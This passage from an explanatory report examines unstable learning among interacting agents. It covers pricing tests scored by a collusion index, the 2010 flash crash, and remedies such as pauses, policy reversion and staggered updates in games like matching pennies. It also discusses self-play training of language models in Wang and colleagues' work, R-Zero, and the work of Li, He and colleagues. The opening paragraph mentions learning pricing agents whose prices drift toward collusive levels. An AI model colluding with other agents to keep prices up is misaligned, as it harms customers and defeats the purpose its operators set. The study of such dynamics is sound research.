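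Recording the whole sequence can also reveal events that a final average hides. In one of Murthy and Pandey's tests, demand temporarily fell to 40% of its normal level, and prices dropped and stayed low for the rest of the episode, yet the average collusion index was close to that of the other runs. The researchers attribute a 7.5% loss of profit to the shock. If prices had not changed, the lost demand alone would have reduced profit by 10%, so the figure does not show that prices' failure to recover harmed the firms.

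As an example of a pause, Hammond and colleagues cite the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading stopped temporarily. High-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash, though later studies concluded that they did not cause it. A pause gives people time to intervene in a fast-moving market, but it does not change what a learner will do next, so the blind agent would resume its cycle where it left off.

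Reverting to an earlier policy helps only if that policy is good and learning then stops or changes. Reverting by one update would just move the blind agent to the other side of its cycle, where it would earn the same reward. If it returned almost to the even mix, its swings would grow again within a few updates.

Staggering the updates is more promising when agents overshoot because they all respond at once. If the players in matching pennies take turns, so that each responds to the other's latest policy, the limit on β′ near the even mix rises from about 14 to 199 at α = 0.01. At β′ = 40, a small deviation then shrinks by 1% per round instead of growing by 7%.

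Taking turns also separates the XOR agents that stayed synchronised at β′ = 1000. From the same starting policies, their chances of choosing Left reach 41% and 97% after one round, and they soon choose different actions almost every time. But taking turns can't help when a single blind agent causes its own cycle, or when all agents share one policy, because there is only one policy to update. In Jordan's three-player game, the policies still spiral outwards at β′ = 40 when the players take turns.

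Experiments with language models give partial support. Wang and colleagues prevented the salesperson's collapse by updating the customer half as often, at one tenth the learning rate, and by sometimes pairing each model with an older version of the other. They removed these measures only all at once, so the experiment does not show which was necessary. R-Zero freezes one model while the other learns, yet its questions still recurred across rounds.

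Li, He and colleagues added a lasting record of earlier questions and penalised new ones that resembled them. They also judged similarity by the reasoning a question requires instead of its wording, and mixed some old questions into the training data. With these changes, a four-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds, and its average score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 before training to 52.6, while R-Zero reached 49.1 in three rounds.
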